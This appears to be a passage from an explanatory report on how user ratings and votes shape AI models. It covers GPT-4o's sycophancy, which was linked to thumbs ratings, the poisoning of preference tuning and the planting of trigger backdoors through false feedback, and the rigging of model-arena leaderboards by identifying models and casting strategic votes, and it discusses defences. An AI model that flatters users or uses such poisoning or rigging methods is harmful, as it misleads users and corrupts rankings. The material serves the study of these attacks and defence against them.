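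OpenAI explained that the update had added a new score to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the flattery.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only part of OpenAI's explanation. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main training score, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that memory could make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This was an early assessment, and we can't say how much of the flattery the ratings caused because OpenAI didn't publish an experiment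 that removed only the thumbs score.

Sincere ratings could plausibly have this effect. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy an enthusiastic yes and press thumbs-up at once. They find out months later whether the advice was good, and by then they are unlikely to change the rating. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

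Some researchers doubt that a rating always expresses a settled preference, even at the moment someone gives it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices after they had compared pieces of text, and they didn't notice 91% of the swaps.

OpenAI's tests before release had much the same weakness as the training, since a flattering model will do well in a test that relies on people's ratings if those people reward flattery. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for flattery and released the update because of the good results from users.

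In its two statements, made within days of withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs ratings or say how much weight they would have in future.

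### Why it is harder to remove than vandalism

Many vandals are easy to spot. Crowdworkers judged more than half of the human messages in BlenderBot's adversarial conversations to be bad. AI-written answers are more likely to look unusually good. Two people rated the answers in Xu and Malkin's survey without relying on the copying and typing records, and they found those from suspected AI users more polished and more detailed. A host that keeps the best-written entries may therefore keep more of the AI-written ones.

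A contributor's record doesn't help much either. Xu and Malkin admitted only people with an approval rate above 98% on their platform, and still suspected most of the MTurk group. In the Prolific records, researchers approved 99.6% of ChatGPT-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Among the assisted submissions for which researchers had made a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI, and the researchers had paid for all of them.

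Banning the heaviest AI users could still work. Of the 408 workers, 21 made 64.1% of the AI-assisted submissions, and without them the share of all submissions that were AI-assisted would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. But the host would have to identify them first. Banning everyone who had ever used ChatGPT for a task would remove two-thirds of the workers to get rid of 1% of the submissions.

Bans make no sense for the other two problems. On the imaginary voting site, banning the 50 enthusiasts would throw away 6,000 honest votes. The ChatGPT users who rewarded flattery had used the buttons as OpenAI intended, so OpenAI had to change how it used their ratings.

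## How false ratings from users change a trained model

In the library example, Marek could write a false answer on the feedback page. A commercial chatbot user has less power because the chatbot writes the answers. The user can only send messages and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Developers have had reasons to think ratings are fairly safe. Everyone else's ratings should outweigh one malicious user's, and nobody can upvote an answer that the chatbot never gives. Many researchers also believed that preference tuning changes a model's tone and style but not its knowledge. If so, false ratings might make a chatbot more flattering, as sincere ones probably did with GPT-4o, but they couldn't teach it false information. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions at MIT and found that a user could get around the supposed limits, at least with a small model.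 They have since revised the paper and added harder tests, which had mixed results.

### What the user controls

Each piece of feedback consists of a message, an answer and a rating. The user chooses the message and the rating but can't edit the answer. However, the message strongly influences the answer. For example, people got Tay to repeat slurs.

An attacker writes a message that makes the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker presses thumbs-up when the model gives the false statement, and can press thumbs-down when it gives the true one. The attacker does this hundreds of times and waits for the developer to train on the ratings. After that, the model is more likely to give the false statement when other people ask about the subject, even though they never see the attacker's message.

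Hilel and colleagues' main example is the "wag", an animal they invented and placed in the African jungle. Nothing in the model's earlier training data described such an animal, so any later preference for the claim that wags exist must have come from the poisoned feedback.

### How one upvote changes a probability

Hilel and colleagues trained their model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) designed the method because such marks are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons between two answers. KTO matched or beat a leading comparison-based method on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A developer with many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could reasonably choose it.

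For each rated answer, KTO calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. In its simplest form, the formula is:

loss = 1 − σ( f × β × (r − z) )

- f is the rating: +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- r measures how much more likely the answer has become during training. It is the natural logarithm of p/p₀, where p is the probability that the model now gives this answer to this message, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training.
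- z is the average of r over all the answers the model might now give to the message. It measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy in general. In practice, the training program estimates it from a small batch of examples.
- β controls how quickly the loss levels off as r moves away from z. The usual value is 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. σ(0) is 0.5.

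After a thumbs-up, training can reduce the loss by increasing r, which makes the answer more likely. After a thumbs-down, it makes the answer less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues' full version also weights good and bad answers separately, but both weights are 1 by default.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a message, one true and one false, and gives each half the time. A user upvotes the false answer. Training has not started, so r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. Suppose training can adjust only one number, a score that is 0 when the answers are equally likely and rises as the false one becomes more likely. The loss initially falls by 0.0125 per unit increase in this score, which is the slope of σ at zero (0.25) times β (0.1) times the probability of the true answer (0.5). With a step size of 8, the score rises by 8 × 0.0125 = 0.1, and the probability of the false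 answer rises from 50% to 52.5%. A second upvote raises it to about 54.9%.

The step size is made up, and a real model has billions of parameters instead of one score. But the calculation shows how a single bit of feedback on an answer the user didn't write can make that answer more likely.

### Why the model must give the false answer only some of the time

Upvotes would have little effect if the attacker ordered the model to state the falsehood every time, because the model would already be giving the answer that the upvotes reward. If the false answer already has a probability of 99%, the same upvote raises it to only 99.002%.

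An attacker has few chances to upvote a false answer that the model almost never gives. If the answer has a probability of 1%, the attacker would have to send about 100 messages to see it once. An upvote would then raise the probability to about 1.2%, a large relative increase.

The average effect of a message on the score depends on the chance that the false answer appears, p, multiplied by the room left for that chance to grow, 1 − p. This product is largest when p is one half, about 25 times its value when p is 1% or 99%. Hilel and colleagues gave a similar explanation in words, and designed their messages to make the two answers roughly equally likely.

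KTO has some built-in tolerance for bad ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that an example has almost no influence once r − z becomes extreme, and they suggest that this helps the method ignore mislabelled answers. This tolerance is little help against this attack because r is zero for every example at the start of training, so the formula gives false and honest ratings the same weight.

The effect spreads to other people's questions because training on one message adjusts parameters that the model also uses for similar messages. Hilel and colleagues therefore tried a second version in which the attacker's message also contained an ordinary question about the subject, to make it more like what other people ask.

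### What happened in the experiments

Hilel and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta, a freely available model with 7 billion parameters. In the basic experiment, they trained it on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200, or 10%, were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and represented honest users' feedback.

In the first tests, the attacker could write the false answers directly into the training data. Ordinary users don't have that access, so the results give an upper limit on what poisoned feedback can do. The model chose the false statement in 97% of test questions about the invented animals. Its score on a shortened general-knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% before training to 62.9% after.

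The attack was less successful in the realistic tests, in which the attacker supplied only messages and ratings. Before training, the model chose the false statements about invented animals 5% of the time. This rate rose to 51% with the basic attack and 65% when the attacker's message included an ordinary question. The general-knowledge score stayed around 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

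The team also invented financial news, such as a report that Apple had cancelled the iPhone 17. The model chose the false headlines 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% of the time after it. Hilel and colleagues attribute the 34% rate to the weakness of a small model that often makes things up.

In a third experiment, the attacker upvoted computer code that didn't check whether it had connected to the genuine website. A criminal could exploit this flaw to intercept private data. The model's preference for the insecure code rose from 0–3% to 53%. This took much more poisoned data, 2,000 of the 5,000 examples (40%). The first version of the paper says that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to shift the model's behaviour, but this experiment used 2,000.

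In the tests on invented animals and news, the percentages show how often the model assigned a higher probability to a false statement than to a true one. A model with no preference would score 50%. A score of 51% therefore means that the model had lost its strong preference for the true statement, and 65% means that it moderately favored the false one. Neither figure means that the chatbot would tell most people that wags exist. At least some of the invented facts appeared in both training and testing, so the results are better evidence that the effect spreads to new questions than that it spreads to new claims.

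The revised paper also let the model answer in its own words and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The attack using invented facts and news failed until 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, and even then it succeeded in only 16% of answers. The insecure code attack succeeded in 60%, possibly because the model could already write the flaw and only had to do so more often, whereas it had to learn about wags from scratch.

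Another team found a similar gap between preferring an answer and giving it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A tenth of the pairs rewarded hostility towards AI whenever the subject came up. Two models learned to prefer the hostile answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but on new questions they were hostile only 30% and 7% of the time. The paper suggests this may happen because DPO rewards the difference in likelihood between two answers without directly making the better one likely. The attacker in these tests could also write the answers, so a user with only rating buttons would probably have less effect.

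The revised *LLM Hypnosis* reports that its attack works with DPO as well as KTO, so the weakness doesn't depend on one training formula. However, the free-form results are much stronger evidence that one user can change a coding habit in the model's answers to everyone than that one user can add a new fact to them.

### An earlier attack that used only messages

A malicious user may not need rating buttons. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who collects users' messages, has the chatbot answer them again during training, and uses a reward model to score the answers. The attacker can't edit the scores but can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

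Chen and colleagues looked for messages that led a small public model to write toxic answers that a reward model still scored highly. They then added a common word, such as the name of a political figure, to these messages as a trigger. A chatbot trained on enough of these messages learns to associate the trigger with toxic answers, because the developer's reward model keeps giving those answers high scores.

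Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and on smaller models. When 1% of the training messages were poisoned, Llama 2's answers were 26.5% more toxic with the trigger than without it. A second method, which used a program to optimise the wording of the messages, increased the difference to 226.9%. They estimated that two to ten attackers could supply the 1%, based on how many messages a typical user contributed to an earlier OpenAI dataset.

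The 226.9% difference with 1% of messages poisoned probably exaggerates the danger. When the team raised the poisoned share to 5%, the difference fell to 36.2%, and it never got above 80% after that, even when half the messages were poisoned. More poison should not make an attack so much weaker, so chance may have played a large part in the result at 1%. The reward models were also simple, judging only whether an answer was toxic or how positive it sounded, not whether it was helpful.

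Chen and colleagues showed that a host can't make a channel safe just by removing the thumbs buttons. If the developer trains on users' messages, users can still influence the model through the messages they choose to send.

### Does the number or the share of bad examples matter?

Meta's set of heart reactions had a million examples. An attacker who had to poison 10% of a set that size, as in the basic wag experiment, would need 100,000 false ratings. If 200 were enough regardless of the set's size, one determined person could submit them in a few days.

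The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. To create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when someone uses a trigger phrase, they hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the text, each containing the trigger followed by gibberish.

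The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text.

When researchers trained existing models on sample answers, poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This fits an earlier result from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and others, 2023), in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made models treat a chosen phrase as negative.

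Souly and colleagues didn't test preference tuning, and there are good reasons to doubt that 250 false ratings would affect a model as much as 250 false documents. Whoever writes a false document chooses every word, and the model learns to imitate the text. A rating only makes an existing answer somewhat more or less likely, and KTO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy, which limits how much ratings can change it.

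A rare trigger phrase also makes the attack easier, because almost nothing in the clean data contradicts what the poisoned data teaches the model about it. Someone who wants a chatbot to give false news about the Federal Reserve has to outweigh everything in the model's training data about it, and perhaps other users' ratings too. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour to teach.

People who submit false ratings have one advantage over those who poison pretraining data. Ratings enter near the end of training, so there is less later training to weaken their effect. The effect of poisoned pretraining data has to last through all the later stages, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would last through a realistic version of them.

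Hilel and colleagues' news experiment provides more direct evidence, because they varied the numbers of poisoned and honest examples separately. With 2,000 honest examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones increased how often the model chose false headlines from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 honest examples, the same 1,000 increased it from 32% to 73%. The poisoned share fell from a third to an eleventh, but the increase shrank only from 58 percentage points to 41. The number of false ratings therefore seems to matter more than their share, although honest feedback does reduce their effect.

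That conclusion applies only to the two-statement test and to at most 10,000 honest examples. Getting false news into free-form answers took 5,000 poisoned examples, half of the training set. This result doesn't show whether 5,000 would also be enough in a set of a million.

Even if the effect on the model depends only on the number of false ratings, the relevant number is how many are used in training. A developer who trains on a random 1% of ratings would use about 250 of an attacker's 25,000.

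### Would this work on a commercial chatbot?

These experiments used small models and simulated users. Hilel and colleagues tested one model, two invented animals, four false headlines and one type of coding flaw. Souly and colleagues used larger models, but none had more than 13 billion parameters. Bigger models would not necessarily resist better, since Wan and Wallace found them more vulnerable to poisoned examples.

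The simulated honest users also did unusually little to counter the attack. Zephyr had already trained on the UltraFeedback examples, so seeing them again changed little, and the examples were unrelated to the attacker's subjects. On a real service, some people would ask about interest rates and downvote a false answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when people disagree about the same two answers, KTO with its default weights moves the model towards the majority's choice. That would protect popular subjects better than obscure ones, because few honest people rate answers about obscure subjects.

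The type of training also matters. Hilel and colleagues trained the chatbot directly on the ratings, whereas Meta used its hearts to train a reward model. False ratings might teach a reward model to give a high score to a statement about wags. But the chatbot could earn that score only by making the statement during training, which it would hardly ever do in reply to an ordinary question. The attack should therefore be harder, unless the developer also reuses the attacker's messages, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Neither team tested the two together.

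False news planted through ratings may be old by the time it has any effect, because ratings don't change the model until the developer next updates it. Many chatbots now search the web for news anyway. A bad coding habit doesn't go out of date in the same way, and the free-form tests suggest it is also easier to teach.

Meta describes its safeguards for heart ratings more specifically than OpenAI does for thumbs ratings. But Meta relied on a safety score instead of major filtering. Such a score is designed to catch dangerous or abusive answers, so a polite false statement about an animal would probably pass.

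Hilel and colleagues told major commercial providers about the attack. They say most providers reveal too little about their internal processes for outsiders to know whether existing filters would stop it. Their experiments are good evidence that a developer shouldn't train directly on unfiltered ratings, but they can't show that any commercial chatbot has this weakness today.

### Possible defences

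Chen and colleagues propose that developers check high-scoring answers with several reward models and discard any that at least one model flags as toxic. They did not test this, and they expect attackers to look for messages that none of the models flags. The check would also do little against the wag, because the false statement is not toxic.

Wan and Wallace found that filtering the training data, the most obvious defence, gave only moderate protection and made the model less accurate. To counter the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, a developer could look for upvoted answers that repeat a statement from the user's message. This would catch the simplest version of the attack, but it could also flag honest users who ask a chatbot to repeat or correct their text. Filters that score contributors might catch someone who submits hundreds of ratings about one obscure animal, but the attacker could spread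 the ratings across many accounts.

Another approach is to change the training formula so that it tolerates some wrong ratings. *TPO* (2026) compares several versions of DPO built for this purpose, using data in which an attacker has swapped the better and worse answers in 10% to 40% of the pairs. Swapped pairs are an easier problem than the wag in one respect, because the remaining honest pairs still show the model what people generally prefer. When every rating on a subject comes from the attacker, the data contains no honest ratings to compare them with.

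More training on clean data may also help. Souly and colleagues gave one group of models a backdoor that made them switch from English to German, then continued training them on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, but the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, and they had too few cases to explain why. A developer could more reliably return to a model saved before the ratings, provided somebody notices the problem. In Hilel and colleagues' experiments, the general-knowledge test would not have revealed the problem. The developer would have needed to compare the old and new models on the subjects users had recently rated, including obscure ones.

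## How votes on public model leaderboards are rigged

A false vote on a leaderboard takes effect as soon as the host recalculates the scores, whereas a false rating does no harm until a developer trains on it. Arena and similar websites, including some for synthetic speech and web design, hold votes between pairs of unnamed models, and researchers call all of these sites arenas. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that customers, investors and AI companies treat these rankings as credible evidence of quality. A company therefore has a good reason to push its own model up the rankings.

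### How a vote changes the scores

The formula behind Arena's Bradley–Terry scores says that when models A and B meet, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two scores and e is about 2.718. Models with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and only the difference between the scores matters. The host's software looks for the set of scores that makes the whole record of past votes most probable. It fits all the votes at once, so the order in which they arrived makes no difference, as TTS Arena's *Ranking*, a guide to a leaderboard for synthetic voices, explains.

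Arena publishes its scores on the Elo scale used in chess. A model with score A should beat a model with score B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

A simpler system updates the scores after every contest. The winner gains a fixed step size multiplied by the chance it had of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. This makes it easy to see how a vote can help a model that isn't in the contest. Suppose the step size is 4, and an attacker wants model A, with 1198 points, to overtake model B, with 1200. The leaderboard shows the attacker answers from B and a weaker model, C, which has 1100 points. B's answer is better, so an honest vote would raise its score by 4 × 0.36 ≈ 1.4 points. The attacker votes for C instead, so B loses 4 × 0.64 ≈ 2.6 points and falls to 1197.4, which puts A ahead.

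Arena used this system at first but later switched to fitting scores to all votes together, according to Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. A single vote now has much less effect on an established model. If B had been in 10,000 evenly matched contests, the false vote would lower its score by only about 0.04 points, and the attacker would need around 45 such votes to close the gap. But each model's score still depends on the scores of the opponents it has faced, so a new vote on any pair shifts the whole table slightly.

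### Recognising an anonymous model

Because the models are unnamed, an attacker has to work out which one wrote each answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) first asked the models, "Who are you?" This often worked, but the answer usually gave only the model's family, such as Llama, and Arena already discards votes when an answer contains a model's name.

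The researchers' second method could identify a model even when its answers didn't include its name. They sent 22 models the same questions, collected 50 answers from each model to each question, and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With the best questions, the classifier could tell a target model from the others with over 95% accuracy. Maths questions and questions in languages other than English worked especially well.

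A company promoting its own model has the strongest motive to cheat and can also recognise that model's answers most easily. It can log every answer the model sends out and check Arena's answers against the log, or it can add a hidden statistical watermark to the model's text.

Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes from Arena. The simulated attacker entered contests between randomly chosen models, voted for the target model whenever the classifier flagged a response as the target's, and otherwise skipped the vote.

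| Model and change in rank | Votes on the target | Contests entered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The attacker had to enter many contests because each of the 129 models on the leaderboard appears in only about 1.5% of them. Models near the top usually have more votes already, which makes their rankings harder to change.

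A real attacker would probably cast more votes than the table shows, because its totals seem too small to include votes cast on false alarms. If the classifier gave a false alarm in 5% of the contests without the target, there would be about three false alarms for every correct detection. False alarms don't make the attack impractical, because the votes cast on them are spread over many models. When Huang and colleagues lowered the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 90%, the number of contests needed for LLaMA 13B to climb 50 places rose only from 80,000 to 100,000.

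### Voting in every contest

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears makes no use of more than 98% of the contests. Min and colleagues describe an attacker who votes in nearly all of them. In one version, the attacker has a copy of the past votes, tests how each possible new vote would change the scores, and casts the one that most helps the target against the model ranked directly above it. In the other, the attacker has only the published scores and estimates each vote's effect with the formula that updates scores one contest at a time.

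Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million past votes. In one test, an attacker who knew every model's identity tried to promote a model ranked 92nd. The model rose five places after 5,000 contests, compared with at most one when the attacker voted only on the target. After 50,000 contests it had risen 22 places, compared with 13. In another test, the target gained five or six places even though it never appeared in the new contests.

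Two estimates of the votes required to improve a ranking can't be compared directly, because the teams count votes differently. Min and colleagues say that an attacker needs only hundreds of new votes, and they count every contest the attacker enters. Huang and colleagues report roughly one thousand, but they count only votes on contests where the attacker has recognised the target. Moving LLaMA 13B up one place took 126 votes by Huang and colleagues' method and 10,000 by Min and colleagues' method.

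After the attacker had entered 20,000 contests under each strategy, voting in all of them gained the target roughly twice as many places as voting only in those where it appeared. The advantage was far less than a hundredfold because a vote between two other models helps the target much less than a vote for it. The figure of "hundreds" of votes also seems to apply only to small gains in favourable cases, since the model ranked 92nd needed about 1,000 votes for each of its first five places.

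An attacker who votes in every matchup must recognise every model, which is harder than recognising one. Min and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 models, and it identified the right one about 79% of the time on new questions. In a smaller simulation that relied on such classifiers, target models rose by an average of five places when the attacker had the past votes and three with only the public scores. Arena publishes some of its vote data so that outsiders can check the rankings. Withholding that data would weaken this attack but wouldn't stop it.

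### Making false votes expensive

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack with a formula:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of the classifier

On a site with no defences, an attacker needs only one account, and each action (voting or entering a contest) costs almost nothing. The main expense is the classifier, which Huang and colleagues estimate at $440 or less, the cost of collecting the models' answers to 200 questions.

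Arena was somewhat less exposed than that, because it already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how much one visitor could do, and checks for malicious users. After Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, Arena worked with them on further defences. When they wrote the paper, it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated visitors. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't mention any of these measures, so it doesn't show which are in force.

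Logins raise the price of each account, especially if the host requires a phone number or an established social media profile. Rate limits raise the number of accounts an attacker needs. If each account could enter 50 contests, the attacker in the table who moved Gemini from second to first would need 900 accounts. Requiring a CAPTCHA for every vote adds a small fee per vote, because attackers can pay a service to solve it. Most honest visitors already have an email address or phone number, but Huang and colleagues warn that visitors may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

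A host can also refuse to count votes on questions that someone has used before. An attacker would then have to train a new classifier for each question, at about $2.20 each, and the Gemini attack would cost roughly $99,000. This estimate may be far too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on questions it hadn't seen in training. They tried it on answers from the real Arena site, without voting, and in each test it identified 22 to 30 of 30 answers correctly.

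Another defence is to look for accounts that vote strangely. Huang and colleagues compared each account's votes with those an honest visitor would probably cast. This caught attackers who voted at random when the target model wasn't in the contest, but they could easily avoid detection by following the public ranking in those contests instead. Huang and colleagues then added random errors to the published scores to make attackers who copied them easier to detect. Adding more error caught more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate.

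Min and colleagues also had trouble detecting attackers. They could detect the attacker who used past votes, but when they replaced about 20% of that attacker's votes with normal ones, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The attacker who used only public scores was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

They also tried discarding surprising votes. When they removed every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, the attacker with past votes still gained six places, down from ten. The false vote for C in the earlier example would pass this filter, because C had a 36% chance of beating B. The filter would also remove honest votes for a model that was better than its score suggested, making it harder for that model to rise.

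### Why Bradley–Terry scores share the Borda count's weaknesses

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, argue that arenas share some old problems with elections. They rely on an earlier result that ranking by Bradley–Terry scores amounts to a Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and each candidate gets points for its position. With three candidates, first place might earn three points, second place two and third place one. A candidate therefore benefits from beating any opponent, including one with no chance of winning.

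Suppose 55 voters prefer B to A and 45 prefer A to B. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins by 155 points to 145. Now someone adds a third candidate, C, and first, second and third place earn three, two and one points. B's supporters rank the candidates B, A, C, while A's supporters rank them A, C, B. A gets 45 × 3 + 55 × 2 = 245 points, and B gets 55 × 3 + 45 × 1 = 210. A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

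Voters can get a similar result by lying. A's supporters can rank B last to reduce its points, even if they prefer B to C. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, both tactics have worked in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections.

The arena versions of the attack were tested on just over 100,000 past votes for 55 models, with the attacker able to add up to 10,000 false votes. Under one simple rule, the attacker votes for the target model when it is in the contest and for the worse answer when it is not. The attacker needs to recognise only the target, and can judge the other answers by reading them. This rule raised models by up to 15 places and could put 15 of the 55 in the top five. A slower method, which recalculated the scores to choose each vote, raised models by up to 20 places. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes.

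These figures assume that the attacker always recognises the models. In a separate test, Fleisig and colleagues identified most of the freely downloadable models with over 80% precision by measuring how likely each model was to produce the exact answer. For commercial models, whose probabilities they couldn't see, precision was about 40% to 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

As defences, they suggest requiring verified logins, searching for accounts whose votes always help the same model, and stopping people from viewing many contests without voting. The last measure may achieve little by itself, since Huang and colleagues found that their attack needed about as many contests when the attacker voted at random instead of skipping. Fleisig and colleagues expect false votes to remain hard to detect when a group divides them among its members or when someone lies only part of the time.

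### Adding models to help another model

The tactic in the Borda example also works on a leaderboard. To promote model A over model B, a company can enter more models that usually beat B but lose to A. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding up to ten copies of whichever existing model most helped the one being promoted, assuming that each copy would perform exactly like the original. Most of the promoted models gained between one and seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th.

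Logins and bot checks don't stop this attack, because all the votes can be honest, so the host has to control which models it accepts. Fleisig and colleagues suggested blocking large numbers of similar models and said they knew of no existing protection. However, Arena's policy is to list only models that the public can use, from their original developers. This should make it difficult to enter ten copies of somebody else's model, although a company could still release several similar models of its own.

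The host can also change how it calculates scores. Nauru's elections use a version of the Borda count that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. The tactics seen in Kiribati seem far less effective there. Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With their preferred setting, a win by the top model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts about a third as much. With this change, the largest gain from adding models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. They have not yet tested whether it helps against false votes.

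A company can also benefit from submitting copies of its own model. A new model's score depends partly on luck, and Hays and colleagues proved that each copy gives the company another chance to be lucky. If luck typically moved a score by about 5 points (one standard deviation), the best of ten identical models would score nearly 8 points too high on average.

Arena lets companies test several versions of a model before release, and people disagree about whether this is fair. Arena labels the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, and argues that these votes quickly remove the advantage from this testing. New votes should correct a lucky score, provided there are enough of them to outweigh the old ones.

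### Choosing questions that suit a model

An attacker can also vote honestly but ask only the kind of question that the target model answers well. If the target is unusually good at Hungarian, the attacker asks everything in Hungarian and picks the better answer each time. The attacker doesn't need to recognise any model, and there are no false votes to detect.

Fleisig and colleagues simulated skewed voting by adding up to 10,000 copies of past contests in the language where each target model did best. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with added Hungarian contests, and a small Llama model rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 added contests could change a ranking. When they grouped questions by features such as creativity or maths instead of language, models still gained up to 14 places.

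These estimated gains are probably too high. Fleisig and colleagues included languages with as few as 20 past contests, so a few lucky wins could make a model seem excellent in a language, and the simulation then copied those wins hundreds of times. A real attacker would have to ask new questions, and some of that luck would disappear. They also found larger gains for models with fewer contests in their best language, as we would expect if luck played a part.

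The same doubt applies to their largest reported rise, 45 places, which came from combining added models with chosen questions. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places that way.

Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting questions into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions can't dominate the ranking. But if a rare language counted as much as English, an attacker could take over its small group of votes with fairly little effort. They also describe a scoring formula in which each additional similar contest would count less, but they haven't tested it on real votes.

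TTS Arena has a stricter rule. According to its *Voting*, visitors can type any sentence for the voices to read, but their votes affect the ranking only if they use an unchanged, previously unused sentence from the site's random pool. This should stop attackers from choosing favourable sentences. Arena would lose more by adopting such a rule because it depends on visitors' own questions.

### Suspected rigging on live arenas

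All three teams simulated their attacks on past votes without changing the live rankings. Arena's main text leaderboard also has over 5 million votes, far more than the set Fleisig and colleagues used. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so a gain that took 2,000 false votes in their simulation might take 100,000 on the main leaderboard. Arena's separate rankings for coding and search have closer to 100,000 votes and would be easier to rig.

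A large number of votes doesn't protect a model's rank when its rivals are very close behind. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first in one set of 57,477 votes by removing two. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, but adding a few false ones could have a similar effect.

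In Huang and colleagues' paper, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. Since then, a Reddit user has claimed to have rigged votes on the site with a script and made thousands of dollars by betting on the rankings. Arena disputed that such a script could get past its defences, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

The evidence is better for an attack on a small speech arena. Its host, Pendrokar, reported in *Unusual voting pattern detected (Dec 29th)* that someone had voted about 500 times in one day against a voice model called Kokoro, using only a few stored pairs of recordings. The site hadn't become noticeably more popular, so Pendrokar doubted that the votes were genuine and considered deleting the whole day's data, which would also have removed any honest votes. TTS Arena can be more selective because it ties votes to accounts that are at least 30 days old. It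 looks for groups of accounts that share an internet address or device and favour one model, then removes the suspicious votes and recalculates the ranking.

But legitimate votes can also produce very strange patterns. On an Arabic speech leaderboard, a model called Audar-TTS-V1-Pro won 91 of 92 contests during a surge of votes on July 23, and users complained that the ranking didn't match their experience. Rashad's *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard* describes an audit that concluded the votes were legitimate, because the model was especially good at Saudi and Gulf Arabic. A proposed filter for suspicious votes would have dropped the model from second place to fifteenth.

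## Volunteers who correct others without being asked

The users who complained about the Arabic speech leaderboard left the decision to the people who ran it. When visitors can make corrections themselves, some do. In the library example, Ruth removed a false notice but also added a mistake. Real volunteers who correct others without being asked have similarly mixed records.

### What correctors do to the data

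A corrector can respond to an entry in several ways, and some of them destroy the original.

| Act | Effect on the data |
|---|---|
| Reply | Adds an objection but leaves the false entry in place. A host that trains on conversations may train on the argument too. |
| Flag | Changes nothing until a moderator or an automatic rule responds. |
| Downvote | Adds a negative rating that looks like any other visitor's. |
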